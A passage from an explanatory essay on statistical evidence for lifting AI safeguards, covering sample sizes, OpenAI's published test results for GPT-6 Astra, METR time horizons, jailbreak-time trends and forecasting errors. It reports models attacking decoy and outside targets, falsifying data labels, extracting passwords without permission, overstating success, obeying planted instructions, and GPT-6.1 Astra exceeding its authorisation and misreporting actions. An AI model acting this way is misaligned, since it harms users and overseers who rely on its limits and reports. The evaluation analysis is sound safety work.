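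Extending a test after seeing the result is another way to get extra attempts. Suppose the evaluator plans 2,995 tasks, sees a failure, and continues to 4,740 in the hope of seeing no more. If a second failure turns up, the evaluator extends the test again to about 6,300. Each length is correct for a test planned that way from the start, but allowing both extensions raises the borderline agent's chance of passing from 5% to about 9%.

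The evaluator therefore has to record every attempt, including those the company abandons halfway. Private rehearsals do no harm as long as the official test uses new tasks, because practising on other tasks doesn't make a lucky result on the new ones more likely.

After a safeguard is removed, repeated checks can cause the opposite error, restoring it because of chance variation. The invented company brings its approval rule back if the breach rate exceeds 0.2% in any month. If its agents do only 1,000 tasks a month, three breaches are enough, and agents with a true rate of exactly 0.1% will have three or more in about 8% of months. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 63%. With 10,000 tasks a month, the chance of restoring the rule in any one month falls to about 0.2%.

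### Rare harms and driverless cars

The worst harms are much rarer than 1 in 1,000. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, measured by deaths alone. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

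Researchers can learn more from fewer miles by counting less severe outcomes, which happen more often. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, did this in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They compared crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas:

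- Crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%.
- Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few of them. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so the study couldn't show whether the cars prevent deaths. But even the smallest reduction in the serious-injury interval is substantial, and Waymo showed this with about a fifth of the miles in RAND's calculation.

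The same approach works for agents. If one unauthorised action in 1,000 causes serious damage, an agent at the 0.1% threshold causes serious damage in one task per million. The company would need about 3 million tasks without serious damage to show that rate directly, so counting all unauthorised actions is much more practical. But the company then has to assume that the share causing serious damage stays about the same, and a more capable agent might take fewer unauthorised actions that each do more harm.

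### What the tests of GPT-6 Astra could show

OpenAI published an unusually large set of results when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The best known comes from a test built after the Hugging Face break-in. For that test, OpenAI planted decoy targets around the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

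OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't give the number of runs, but its percentages imply a minimum. In the same test, Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases. If OpenAI counted whole runs and rounded normally, even one case in fewer than 400 runs would have appeared as 0.3% or more, so there were probably at least 400. No attacks in 400 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.75%, which is far below 56% but more than seven times the invented threshold. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI did the 2,995 clean runs needed to show a rate of at most 0.1%.

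The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also varies between publications. It is 55.4% in the system card and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test from later in September. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. These differences do not change the comparison with Astra, but they would matter a great deal if a threshold lay between the figures, so an exit criterion should specify the version of the test.

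Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals (95% interval: 88.4% to 94.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%). The widths of these intervals imply roughly 350 to 400 prompts, which is easily enough to show that Astra did better. However, OpenAI had generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models, so they were bound to work better on those models. OpenAI also tested the model alone, without the public version's classifiers.

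The next table applies the same kind of bound to several counts in the system card. Some come from tests of "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the tests for attacks on outside targets. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran the tests on falsified data.

| Behaviour tested | Failures | Highest rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
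|---|---|---|
| Attacking a decoy target | 0 in at least 400 runs (inferred) | About 0.75% |
| Ignoring an explicit change in permissions (dots) | 0 in 17 cases | 16% |
| Acting on misleading hints (dots) | 0 in 151 tasks | 2.0% |
| Attacking outside targets when the instructions didn't mention internet access | 60 in 499 runs | 15% |
| Attacking outside targets when the instructions ruled out internet access | 2 in 500 runs | 1.3% |
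| Falsifying data labels | 17 in 10,000 runs | 0.25% |
| Falsifying data labels after a prompt explaining the harm | 0 in 20,000 runs | 0.015% |
| Severe misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 34 flags in 54,218 tasks | 0.083% |

OpenAI reports the result for misleading hints as 0.00%, which suggests more precision than a bound of 2% justifies. An agent that ignores one permission change in seven could still pass all 17 permission cases.

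The coding simulation comes closest to the invented criterion. OpenAI took real tasks that its employees had given to Codex, replayed each up to the last turn, and let Astra complete it with simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the result from 0 to 4. A grade of 3 means the model did something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as extracting a password from a running service without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, which received 73.

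If the invented company counted only actions of grade 3 or above, Astra would pass, because its bound of 0.083% is below the 0.1% threshold. But if the monitor missed one serious action in six, the bound would rise to 0.1%, assuming all 34 flags were correct. The result also depends on what the company counts as a breach. Astra received flags of grade 1 or 2 on 13.62% of tasks. Many of these were for faults such as overstating success, which isn't an unauthorised action, but if even one in a hundred of these flags was for an unauthorised action, the total would be well over the threshold.

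### When the formula overstates the evidence

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. In OpenAI's test of how dots handle malicious email, the evaluators ran 100 simulations and sent 166 attack emails in each, and none of the 16,600 emails succeeded. If every email were an independent trial, the success rate would be at most 0.018%. But the emails in one simulation went to the same agent in the same situation, and an agent that is suspicious of the first will probably be suspicious of the rest. If each simulation counts as one trial, the evidence shows only that at most about 3% of such simulations would contain a successful attack.

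The truth is usually somewhere in between. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent trials as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.1, an invented value, the 16,600 emails are worth about 950 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.3%. The invented company should therefore draw its 2,995 tasks from as many projects, customers and tools as it can. Ten variations on each of 300 tasks would take about as long to run and prove much less.

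Attackers break another assumption, that the failure rate stays the same from one trial to the next, because an attacker who sees why one attempt failed will change the next. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an 8.5% chance over 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% for each attempt. A developer could report either figure if the criterion doesn't specify the number of attempts.

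The attacker's knowledge also affects the result. Four outside organisations tested Astra's protections and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safety rules, found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it has since taken measures against these. The outside teams' results therefore didn't show how much a better-informed attacker could do. A criterion based on attacks should specify the attackers' access as well as their effort, and shouldn't rely on a calculated failure rate.

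The formula also applies only to tasks like those in the test. In the UK institute's simulated hacking tasks, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 0.4% when they ruled it out. A company that tested only with instructions ruling it out would measure 0.4%, but if a tenth of its real tasks didn't mention the internet, the rate in live use would be about 1.6%. These tasks were designed to provoke misbehaviour, and Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks, the opposite of the ranking in OpenAI's decoy test.

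A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, notes that Astra's misbehaviour disappeared in tests resembling the Hugging Face incident but fell only two- to threefold in more realistic work. It argues that this is what one would expect if OpenAI had fixed particular failures without fixing their cause. The evidence for this is weaker than the post suggests. OpenAI says that it didn't build training exercises to match the decoy test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The realistic tests also used deliberately ambiguous instructions, so even a well-behaved model would make some mistakes. In those tests, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 3.4% when the models had no rules about when to ask for confirmation, and from 8.0% to 3.0% with the rules that users get by default. But the post is right that the zero result shouldn't be taken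 to represent Astra's behaviour in general, and OpenAI also warns that it provides limited evidence about other tasks.

The length of the work matters too. OpenAI gave dots a series of tasks in which the limits of their authority kept changing. When it increased the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach rose from 8.6% to 19.7%.

This creates a problem for the invented company even if it samples its real tasks perfectly. Once nobody has to approve each action, staff will probably give agents longer and riskier jobs, because approvals were the main burden of assigning them. The evaluator can't sample tasks that people haven't yet thought of assigning. The company could drop the approval rule for a random tenth of its tasks, watch how the work changes, and test again on the new mix before going further.

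### A new model needs new evidence

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also didn't always report its actions accurately. OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within scope and reporting accurately, among other things.

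Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was more capable and had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but could carry on without asking the user and turn to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The result may be because a more persistent model is more likely to work around obstacles, but OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

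OpenAI deserves credit for running fresh tests on the new model and acting on the results. The press accounts give no failure rates and no value for "the bar", so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was slightly or much worse than its predecessor, or what result would allow OpenAI to release it.

Evidence doesn't transfer reliably even between models of the same generation. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task could find a message board with instructions to misbehave, such as by disclosing private information. In the runs where it found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model of Astra's generation that OpenAI released later in September, followed them 11% of the time.

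The invented criterion deals with this by restarting the count of good months for every new model. If developers release a new model every month or two, no model will be in use long enough to complete three monthly tests, and the company will never drop its approval rule. The company can avoid this by lifting the rule for one model at a time. A model that has passed can keep working without approval, while its successor needs approval until it passes too. The drawback is that work done without approval uses a slightly older model, but this gives staff who want the new one a reason to get the tests done.

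Changes other than a new model can also make old results invalid. In OpenAI's realistic work tests, adding the rules on confirmation more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes without any change to the model. Removing or rewording such rules could presumably raise the rate again. New tools or a new harness can have similar effects, so a company that changes any of these after dropping the approval rule should repeat at least part of the test. Rerunning old test tasks takes little work and can catch a large deterioration. If the rate had risen to 1%, a run of 300 tasks would produce at least one bad outcome about 95% of the time, but a run of 300 without any would not be enough to show that the rate was still below 0.1%.

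## Forecasting the date on which a threshold will be met

A company whose agents still take unauthorised actions in 1% of tasks has no reason yet to run a 19,450-task test of whether the rate is below 0.1%. But its staff and customers will want to know roughly when the approval rule might end, and its evaluators need to know when to have the test ready. The usual way to estimate the date is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it.

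### From measurements to a date

The method has five steps.

1. Choose one metric and keep to one version of it, with the same definition, tasks and harness throughout.
2. Transform the values so that steady progress forms a straight line. The logarithm does this for a quantity that grows or shrinks by a constant factor. For a percentage that could end up anywhere between 0 and 100, use the log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).
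3. Fit a line to the transformed values against time.
4. Transform the threshold in the same way and solve for the date at which the line reaches it.
5. State how uncertain that date is.

For exponential growth, step 4 comes down to one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current value).

The logarithm counts the doublings still to come, so a quantity that must grow eightfold needs three. For a quantity that is falling, the formula becomes

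waiting time = halving time × log₂(current value ÷ threshold).

The forecast should start from the fitted line's value today rather than the latest measurement, which may be too high or too low by chance. If the starting value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date is wrong by one doubling time, however far away the threshold is. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the predicted wait by 10%, so it shifts the date more when the threshold is further away.

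Forecasts of percentages need to use log-odds because a percentage can't keep doubling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. Another doubling would bring them to 92% in May 2027, and the next to 184%, which is impossible. On the log-odds scale, the values rise from −1.21 to −0.16, or about 0.15 a month. At that pace, the agents would reach 90% (log-odds of 2.20) about 16 months after October, in early 2028. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, and the same method puts 90% just over 15 months after October. The agreement between the two forecasts only weakly supports the date, since each line rests on two points and both come from the same company's agents over the same months.

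### The invented company's date

Suppose the invented company has tested its agents on 1,000 tasks in each of the last four quarters and found unauthorised actions in 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of them. The rate halves every quarter. It has to fall by another factor of ten to reach 0.1%, and log₂ 10 is about 3.3, so the forecast is 3.3 quarters after the last measurement, or ten months. Using log-odds gives almost the same answer, 3.2 quarters, because the log and log-odds scales barely differ at low rates. Fitting a straight line to the raw percentages would be a bad mistake, because the line reaches 0.1% about eight days after the last measurement and then goes below zero.

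Real measurements would be noisier. The 1% in the last quarter represents ten failures, and the same agents could easily have produced six or fifteen. With 95% confidence, a fit that accounts for this sampling error puts the halving time between 0.8 and 1.3 quarters and the crossing between 2.2 and 5.2 quarters after the last measurement. The ten-month forecast is therefore a range from about six and a half to fifteen and a half months. The range extends further on the late side because the time to reach the threshold grows disproportionately as the decline slows. With 10,000 tasks a quarter and the same observed rates, the range would shrink to between 2.9 and 3.8 quarters.

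That range covers only uncertainty about the fitted line. Future measurements will also scatter around the line, even if the line is correct. When the true rate reaches 0.1%, a test of 1,000 tasks will find no failures about 37% of the time and at least two about 26% of the time. Neither result would show that the forecast was wrong. Quarters with no failures can't be included in a trend fitted to the logarithm of the failure rate, because zero has no logarithm. Rather than drop these quarters, which have the best results, an analyst can fit the trend directly to the failure counts with a method such as Poisson regression.

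Larger tests reduce sampling error, but not the scatter of individual models around the trend. An analyst has to estimate that scatter from the data points, and a few points give a very poor estimate. With many points, a 95% interval for the slope extends about 2 standard errors either side of the estimate. With four points it extends 4.3 standard errors, and with three points 12.7.

The company also can't lift its rule on the day the true rate reaches 0.1%, because an agent at that threshold has only a 5% chance of passing the test. An agent with a rate of 0.05% has an 82% chance of passing the 19,450-task test, and the trend reaches 0.05% one quarter later, after 4.3 quarters. The three months of testing that the criterion requires bring the total to about 5.3 quarters, or 16 months. If the company requires a clean run of 2,995 tasks instead, its agents need a rate of about 0.007% for the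 same chance of passing, which takes 7.2 quarters before testing starts. Using the shorter test therefore adds about 2.9 quarters, almost as long as the 3.3 quarters the rate takes to reach the threshold.

The company should publish the range along with the date, and state which quarters' data it used. It should also say that the forecast is for planning and that only the measured result can end the rule. Otherwise staff will treat the date as a promise, and the pressure to lift the rule will peak on that day whatever the rate is.

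### How METR fits a time horizon

Few metrics in AI safety have a history long enough to forecast from. METR's time horizon does, with values for models going back to 2019. It measures capability, so it can help forecast when a safeguard should start, but not when it would be safe to end one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. To estimate it, METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the successful times as the length of the task. The model then attempts every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight attempts per task, while METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six. Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

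chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of *h* against the release dates of successive frontier models and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A model can reliably succeed at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

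METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The measured doubling time depends on where the series starts. METR (2026) published figures of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

### When the horizon would reach two months

The forum proposal mentioned earlier, to halt AI development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, is a good test of the formula. It sets a threshold for imposing a safeguard, and is used here only because no comparable data series exists for lifting one.

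METR counts working time, so two months is about 333 hours, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The horizon therefore has to grow 28-fold, which takes 4.8 doublings.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches two months |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | April 2027 |
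| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | October 2027 (July 2027 to March 2028) |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (interval 162 to 223) | September 2028 (March 2028 to January 2029) |

The interval in the last row comes from an earlier set of METR's tasks, which gave the same doubling time. METR published no interval for models since 2024. The dates in the table span 17 months, about twice the range that the interval for models since 2023 gives. An interval for a single fit omits the uncertainty from choosing a starting year, so a forecaster should either justify that choice before seeing the dates or report all the dates. The doubling times are also probably slightly too short, because METR (2026) later corrected recent models' horizons downward by up to 20%.

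The starting value is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting at 66 hours would bring the crossing forward to December 2026, and starting at 5 hours would delay it until April 2028. A single recent measurement therefore can't date the crossing precisely, though a line fitted to many models depends less on any one of them.

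METR published newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

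This allows a rough check of the three trends. Starting from 12 hours in early February, they predict the following horizons for 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra:

- 62 hours with a doubling time of 89 days;
- 37 hours with a doubling time of 131 days;
- 25 hours with a doubling time of 196 days.

If a working week means 40 hours, the middle forecast was the closest. The comparison is loose because the new value is second-hand and comes from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that the actual pace was slower than the trend in the most recent window and faster than the trend in the longest one.

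If the forecast restarts from the 40-hour horizon in September, the horizon needs about three more doublings to reach two months. At 3.6 months per doubling, it gets there around August 2027. The three older doubling times now give dates between June 2027 and April 2028, a spread of under 11 months instead of 17. The spread narrowed mostly because fewer doublings remain, which is a good reason to repeat a forecast after every new measurement.

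In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), an outside analyst, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exactly known. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizon estimates were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date the threshold is crossed by about five months, whereas a 10% error in the doubling time moves it by about two months if the forecast starts from February's 12-hour horizon. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

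The proposal's choice of a 50% success rate matters more than any of these errors. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, at 4 hours. Reaching a two-month horizon from there takes 6.4 doublings, which at 131 days each gives a date in July 2028. METR finds similar trends for the two success rates, so requiring 80% mostly adds a delay. A government that wanted to act early would choose 50%, as the proposal does.

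Naam's main objection is that models perform better on test tasks than on real work. From OpenAI's published figures on its own research work, he estimates that its agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. The horizon implied by benchmarks is 33 times as long. Google's figures give about nine minutes. If the halt depended on a two-month horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's real work, it would not come until mid-2030 even if that horizon doubled every 131 days. Naam finds that the horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

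The two kinds of horizon measure human completion time differently, which explains some of the gap. METR's times come from people who are new to a task, and someone who already knows the project can be several times faster. Both measures are valid, but a policy-maker who sets a threshold using one and forecasts with data from the other could get the date wrong by years.

### Jailbreak times and other short series

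Forecasting when a safeguard can end requires measuring protection or behaviour repeatedly in the same way. A promising metric is the time experts need to find a universal jailbreak. A company that had withheld a model because it could help people make biological weapons might release it once that time passed some threshold.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives two such measurements, for leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Both tests used requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the later one took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

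Forty-fold growth in six months is 5.3 doublings, or one about every five weeks. If that rate continued, new systems would reach a hypothetical release threshold of 1,000 hours of expert work in about eight months. But two data points can't show whether growth is exponential or how much individual systems vary around the trend, because an exponential curve can be fitted exactly to any two.

Chance alone could also explain much of the gap. If the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak varies like the wait for a random event, the later system would take at least 40 times as long to break about 2.4% of the time, even if both systems were equally secure. On that assumption, the measurements are good evidence that the later system was harder to break, but the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from two and a half weeks to more than 13 years. Having several experts attack each system separately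 would narrow this interval considerably.

The choice of systems and requests could even remove the trend. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, compares 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Anyone who measured the early system on biology and a later one on other requests would see no progress. The institute also found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and it warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

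Time may not be the best variable to plot these results against. The institute found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability explained about a tenth of the variation). Resistance depended mostly on how much the developer had invested in defences. Extrapolating the results over time therefore assumes that developers will keep increasing that investment at the same rate. A developer could instead invest more to meet an exit criterion sooner, or lose interest and stop improving.

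Attackers' tools also change. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools could sharply reduce the expert time needed to jailbreak a system even if its protections are as good as before, so each new measurement should use both the old method and the best current one. The institute's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no later edition of the trends report to extend the series.

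A third measurement would show whether the points fall roughly on a line, although the resulting interval would still be very wide. Until more measurements are available, two points can support a statement such as "large improvements within six months are possible", which is enough to justify preparing a release test but not announcing a date.

Behavioural series are just as short. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, described in the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 serious flags and GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks later, received 34. Extrapolating from those two counts would have given roughly 20 flags for a model released in October. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra that month but shelved it, and has published no count for it.

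### Tesla's ten billion miles

Some measures are easy to extrapolate but make poor exit criteria. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, a temporary safeguard the company has long said it will remove. According to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision requires about 10 billion miles of training data.

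Over a few months, the fleet adds roughly the same distance each day, so total mileage can be forecast without a logarithm. The waiting time is the remaining distance divided by the daily distance. In January, when the total was about 7 billion miles, Electrek projected that Tesla would reach 10 billion around July. According to Carscoops, the total had passed 10.03 billion by early May, with the fleet adding about 29 million miles a day. The projected date was about two months too late, mainly because customers were driving more with the system switched on.

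The mileage forecast was quite good, but Carscoops also reported that an unsupervised version still didn't appear to be close after the total had passed 10 billion miles. This doesn't refute Musk, who wrote that the data was needed, not that it would be enough. But customers couldn't use the date on which the total passed 10 billion to work out when they could stop watching the road.

A running total of miles can only rise, so it will eventually pass any threshold, even if the cars never get safer. In practice, the criterion works like a sunset date that comes sooner if Tesla sells more cars. The threshold can also change. According to TeslaMagz, Musk had for years given about 6 billion miles as the hurdle for broad regulatory approval, and Tesla had already passed that total when he named the new figure.

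Some miles are also more informative than others. More than 3.7 billion of the 10.03 billion were in cities, where a car meets more pedestrians and junctions than on a motorway. A company can add easy miles faster than hard ones, just as the hypothetical company could fill its test with easy tasks.

An AI developer would make the same mistake by dropping human approval after its agents had completed 10 million approved tasks, or by ending a pause after a fixed number of hours of red-teaming. Such totals are useful as minimum amounts of evidence if the criterion also limits the failures found in that time. The RAND calculation described earlier includes such a limit, since its 275 million miles must be driven without a death. For Tesla, a comparable series would be the distance driven between interventions that prevented a crash. Analysts could plot its logarithm, estimate a doubling time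 and forecast when it would reach a stated level. The forecast date would move later if the cars stopped improving.

Electrek points to a different test, whether the company accepts legal responsibility for the driving, as Waymo does and Tesla does not for Full Self-Driving. Accepting liability is a credible sign that a company trusts its cars' safety, because the company pays for the crashes if it is wrong. But it is a single decision, so there is no trend from which to extrapolate its date.

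## When the trend does not continue

A forecast exit date is based on the assumption that the measured trend will continue. Progress can instead level off above the threshold, change pace, jump, or accelerate because AI is helping to build the next AI.

### A floor above the threshold

The invented company found unauthorised actions in 8%, 4%, 2% and 1% of its agents' tasks in four successive quarters. Steady halving would bring the rate down to 0.1% after another 3.3 quarters. But a different curve, in which *t* is the number of quarters since the first test, fits the same results:

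*r* = 0.25% + 7.75% × 0.47ᵗ.

This curve gives failure rates of 8.0%, 3.9%, 2.0% and 1.05%. In a test of 1,000 tasks, its predictions differ from those of steady halving by at most about one failure, while chance typically moves the count by three to nine. On this curve the rate never falls below 0.25%, so the company would never meet its exit criterion.

When steady halving predicts a rate of 0.1%, the rate on the second curve would be about 0.32%. At that rate, agents would fail about 61 tasks in the 19,450-task test described earlier, which allows 12 failures. The test would therefore keep the company from dropping human approval too early, but the bad forecast would still hurt the staff and customers who had planned around the predicted date.

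The failure rate reaches a floor when some failures have a cause that the company's improvements don't address. For example, suppose one task in 400 comes with two written permissions that contradict each other, so the agent has to breach one of them. Better training and monitoring would remove the other failures but not these. The company could find the floor by sorting failures by cause. Contradictory permissions would account for about 3% of failures in the first test and 24% in the fourth. The fourth test's share is only two or three failures out of ten, but that is enough to justify checking the permissions.

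The company has the least data at low failure rates, where it needs the most precision. Its four tests produced 150 failures, with 80 in the first quarter, when the rate was 80 times the threshold, and only 10 in the last. An estimate based on 80 failures has a standard error of about 11%, compared with 32% for one based on 10. No test has measured a rate below 1%, so the forecast assumes that the trend behind the eightfold fall so far will continue through another tenfold fall. The four counts are statistically compatible even with a rate that never drops below 1%. To keep its precision constant, the company would have had to double the size of the test each time the rate halved, reaching 8,000 tasks in the fourth quarter.

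A rising series can have a ceiling for the same reason. The trend in OpenAI's figures pointed to agents completing 90% of two-to-four-hour research tasks by early 2028. Agents can't reach 90% if more than 10% of those tasks are impossible or too ambiguous to complete.

### A change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the trend, fitted two joined lines for each, and chose the date whose lines had the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 points a year after.

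The best model in early April 2024 scored about 127 on the index. At the earlier pace of 8.3 points a year, the top score would have reached 150 around the start of 2027, but GPT-5 reached it in August 2025, about 17 months sooner. A government that used the earlier pace in April 2024 to schedule safeguards for a model at that level would have planned for more than twice as much time as it had.

The forecaster couldn't have corrected this in April 2024, because a break in the trend only becomes clear after several new records. Even with data to the end of 2025, Epoch's 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

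The estimated date may also be too early. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, but OpenAI released the first of these in September 2024, after the whole interval. Two joined lines can't represent a sudden rise in level, so a jump in September would make the estimated break earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that separate lines for reasoning and other models fitted best, with a one-off jump between them and growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. On a more recent version of the index, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and that non-reasoning models rise 6 points a year.

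Epoch found the acceleration in the index, in METR's time horizons and in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration there. But the three series that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and developers can easily use RL. A company whose exit criterion measures something else, such as whether agents stay within their permissions, shouldn't assume that its own series has sped up too.

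The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had to revise its trend for the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks twice within months. In late 2025 the UK government announced that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute's internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

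Results from Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, show how much such estimates depend on the starting year. The firm used METR's method with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column of the table shows how long an eightfold increase would take at each doubling time.

| Estimate of cyber progress | Doubling time | Time for an eightfold increase |
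|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months |

AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 4.9 doublings, until about January 2029 at the November pace or September 2027 at the February pace. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to measure its horizon precisely, and AISI has human timings for only some of them, but both dates were probably more than a year too late.

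AISI checked whether the trend depended on any one model and found that leaving one out moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend therefore fitted the past well, but the next two models still departed from it. The institute warns that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

### Jumps between one model and the next

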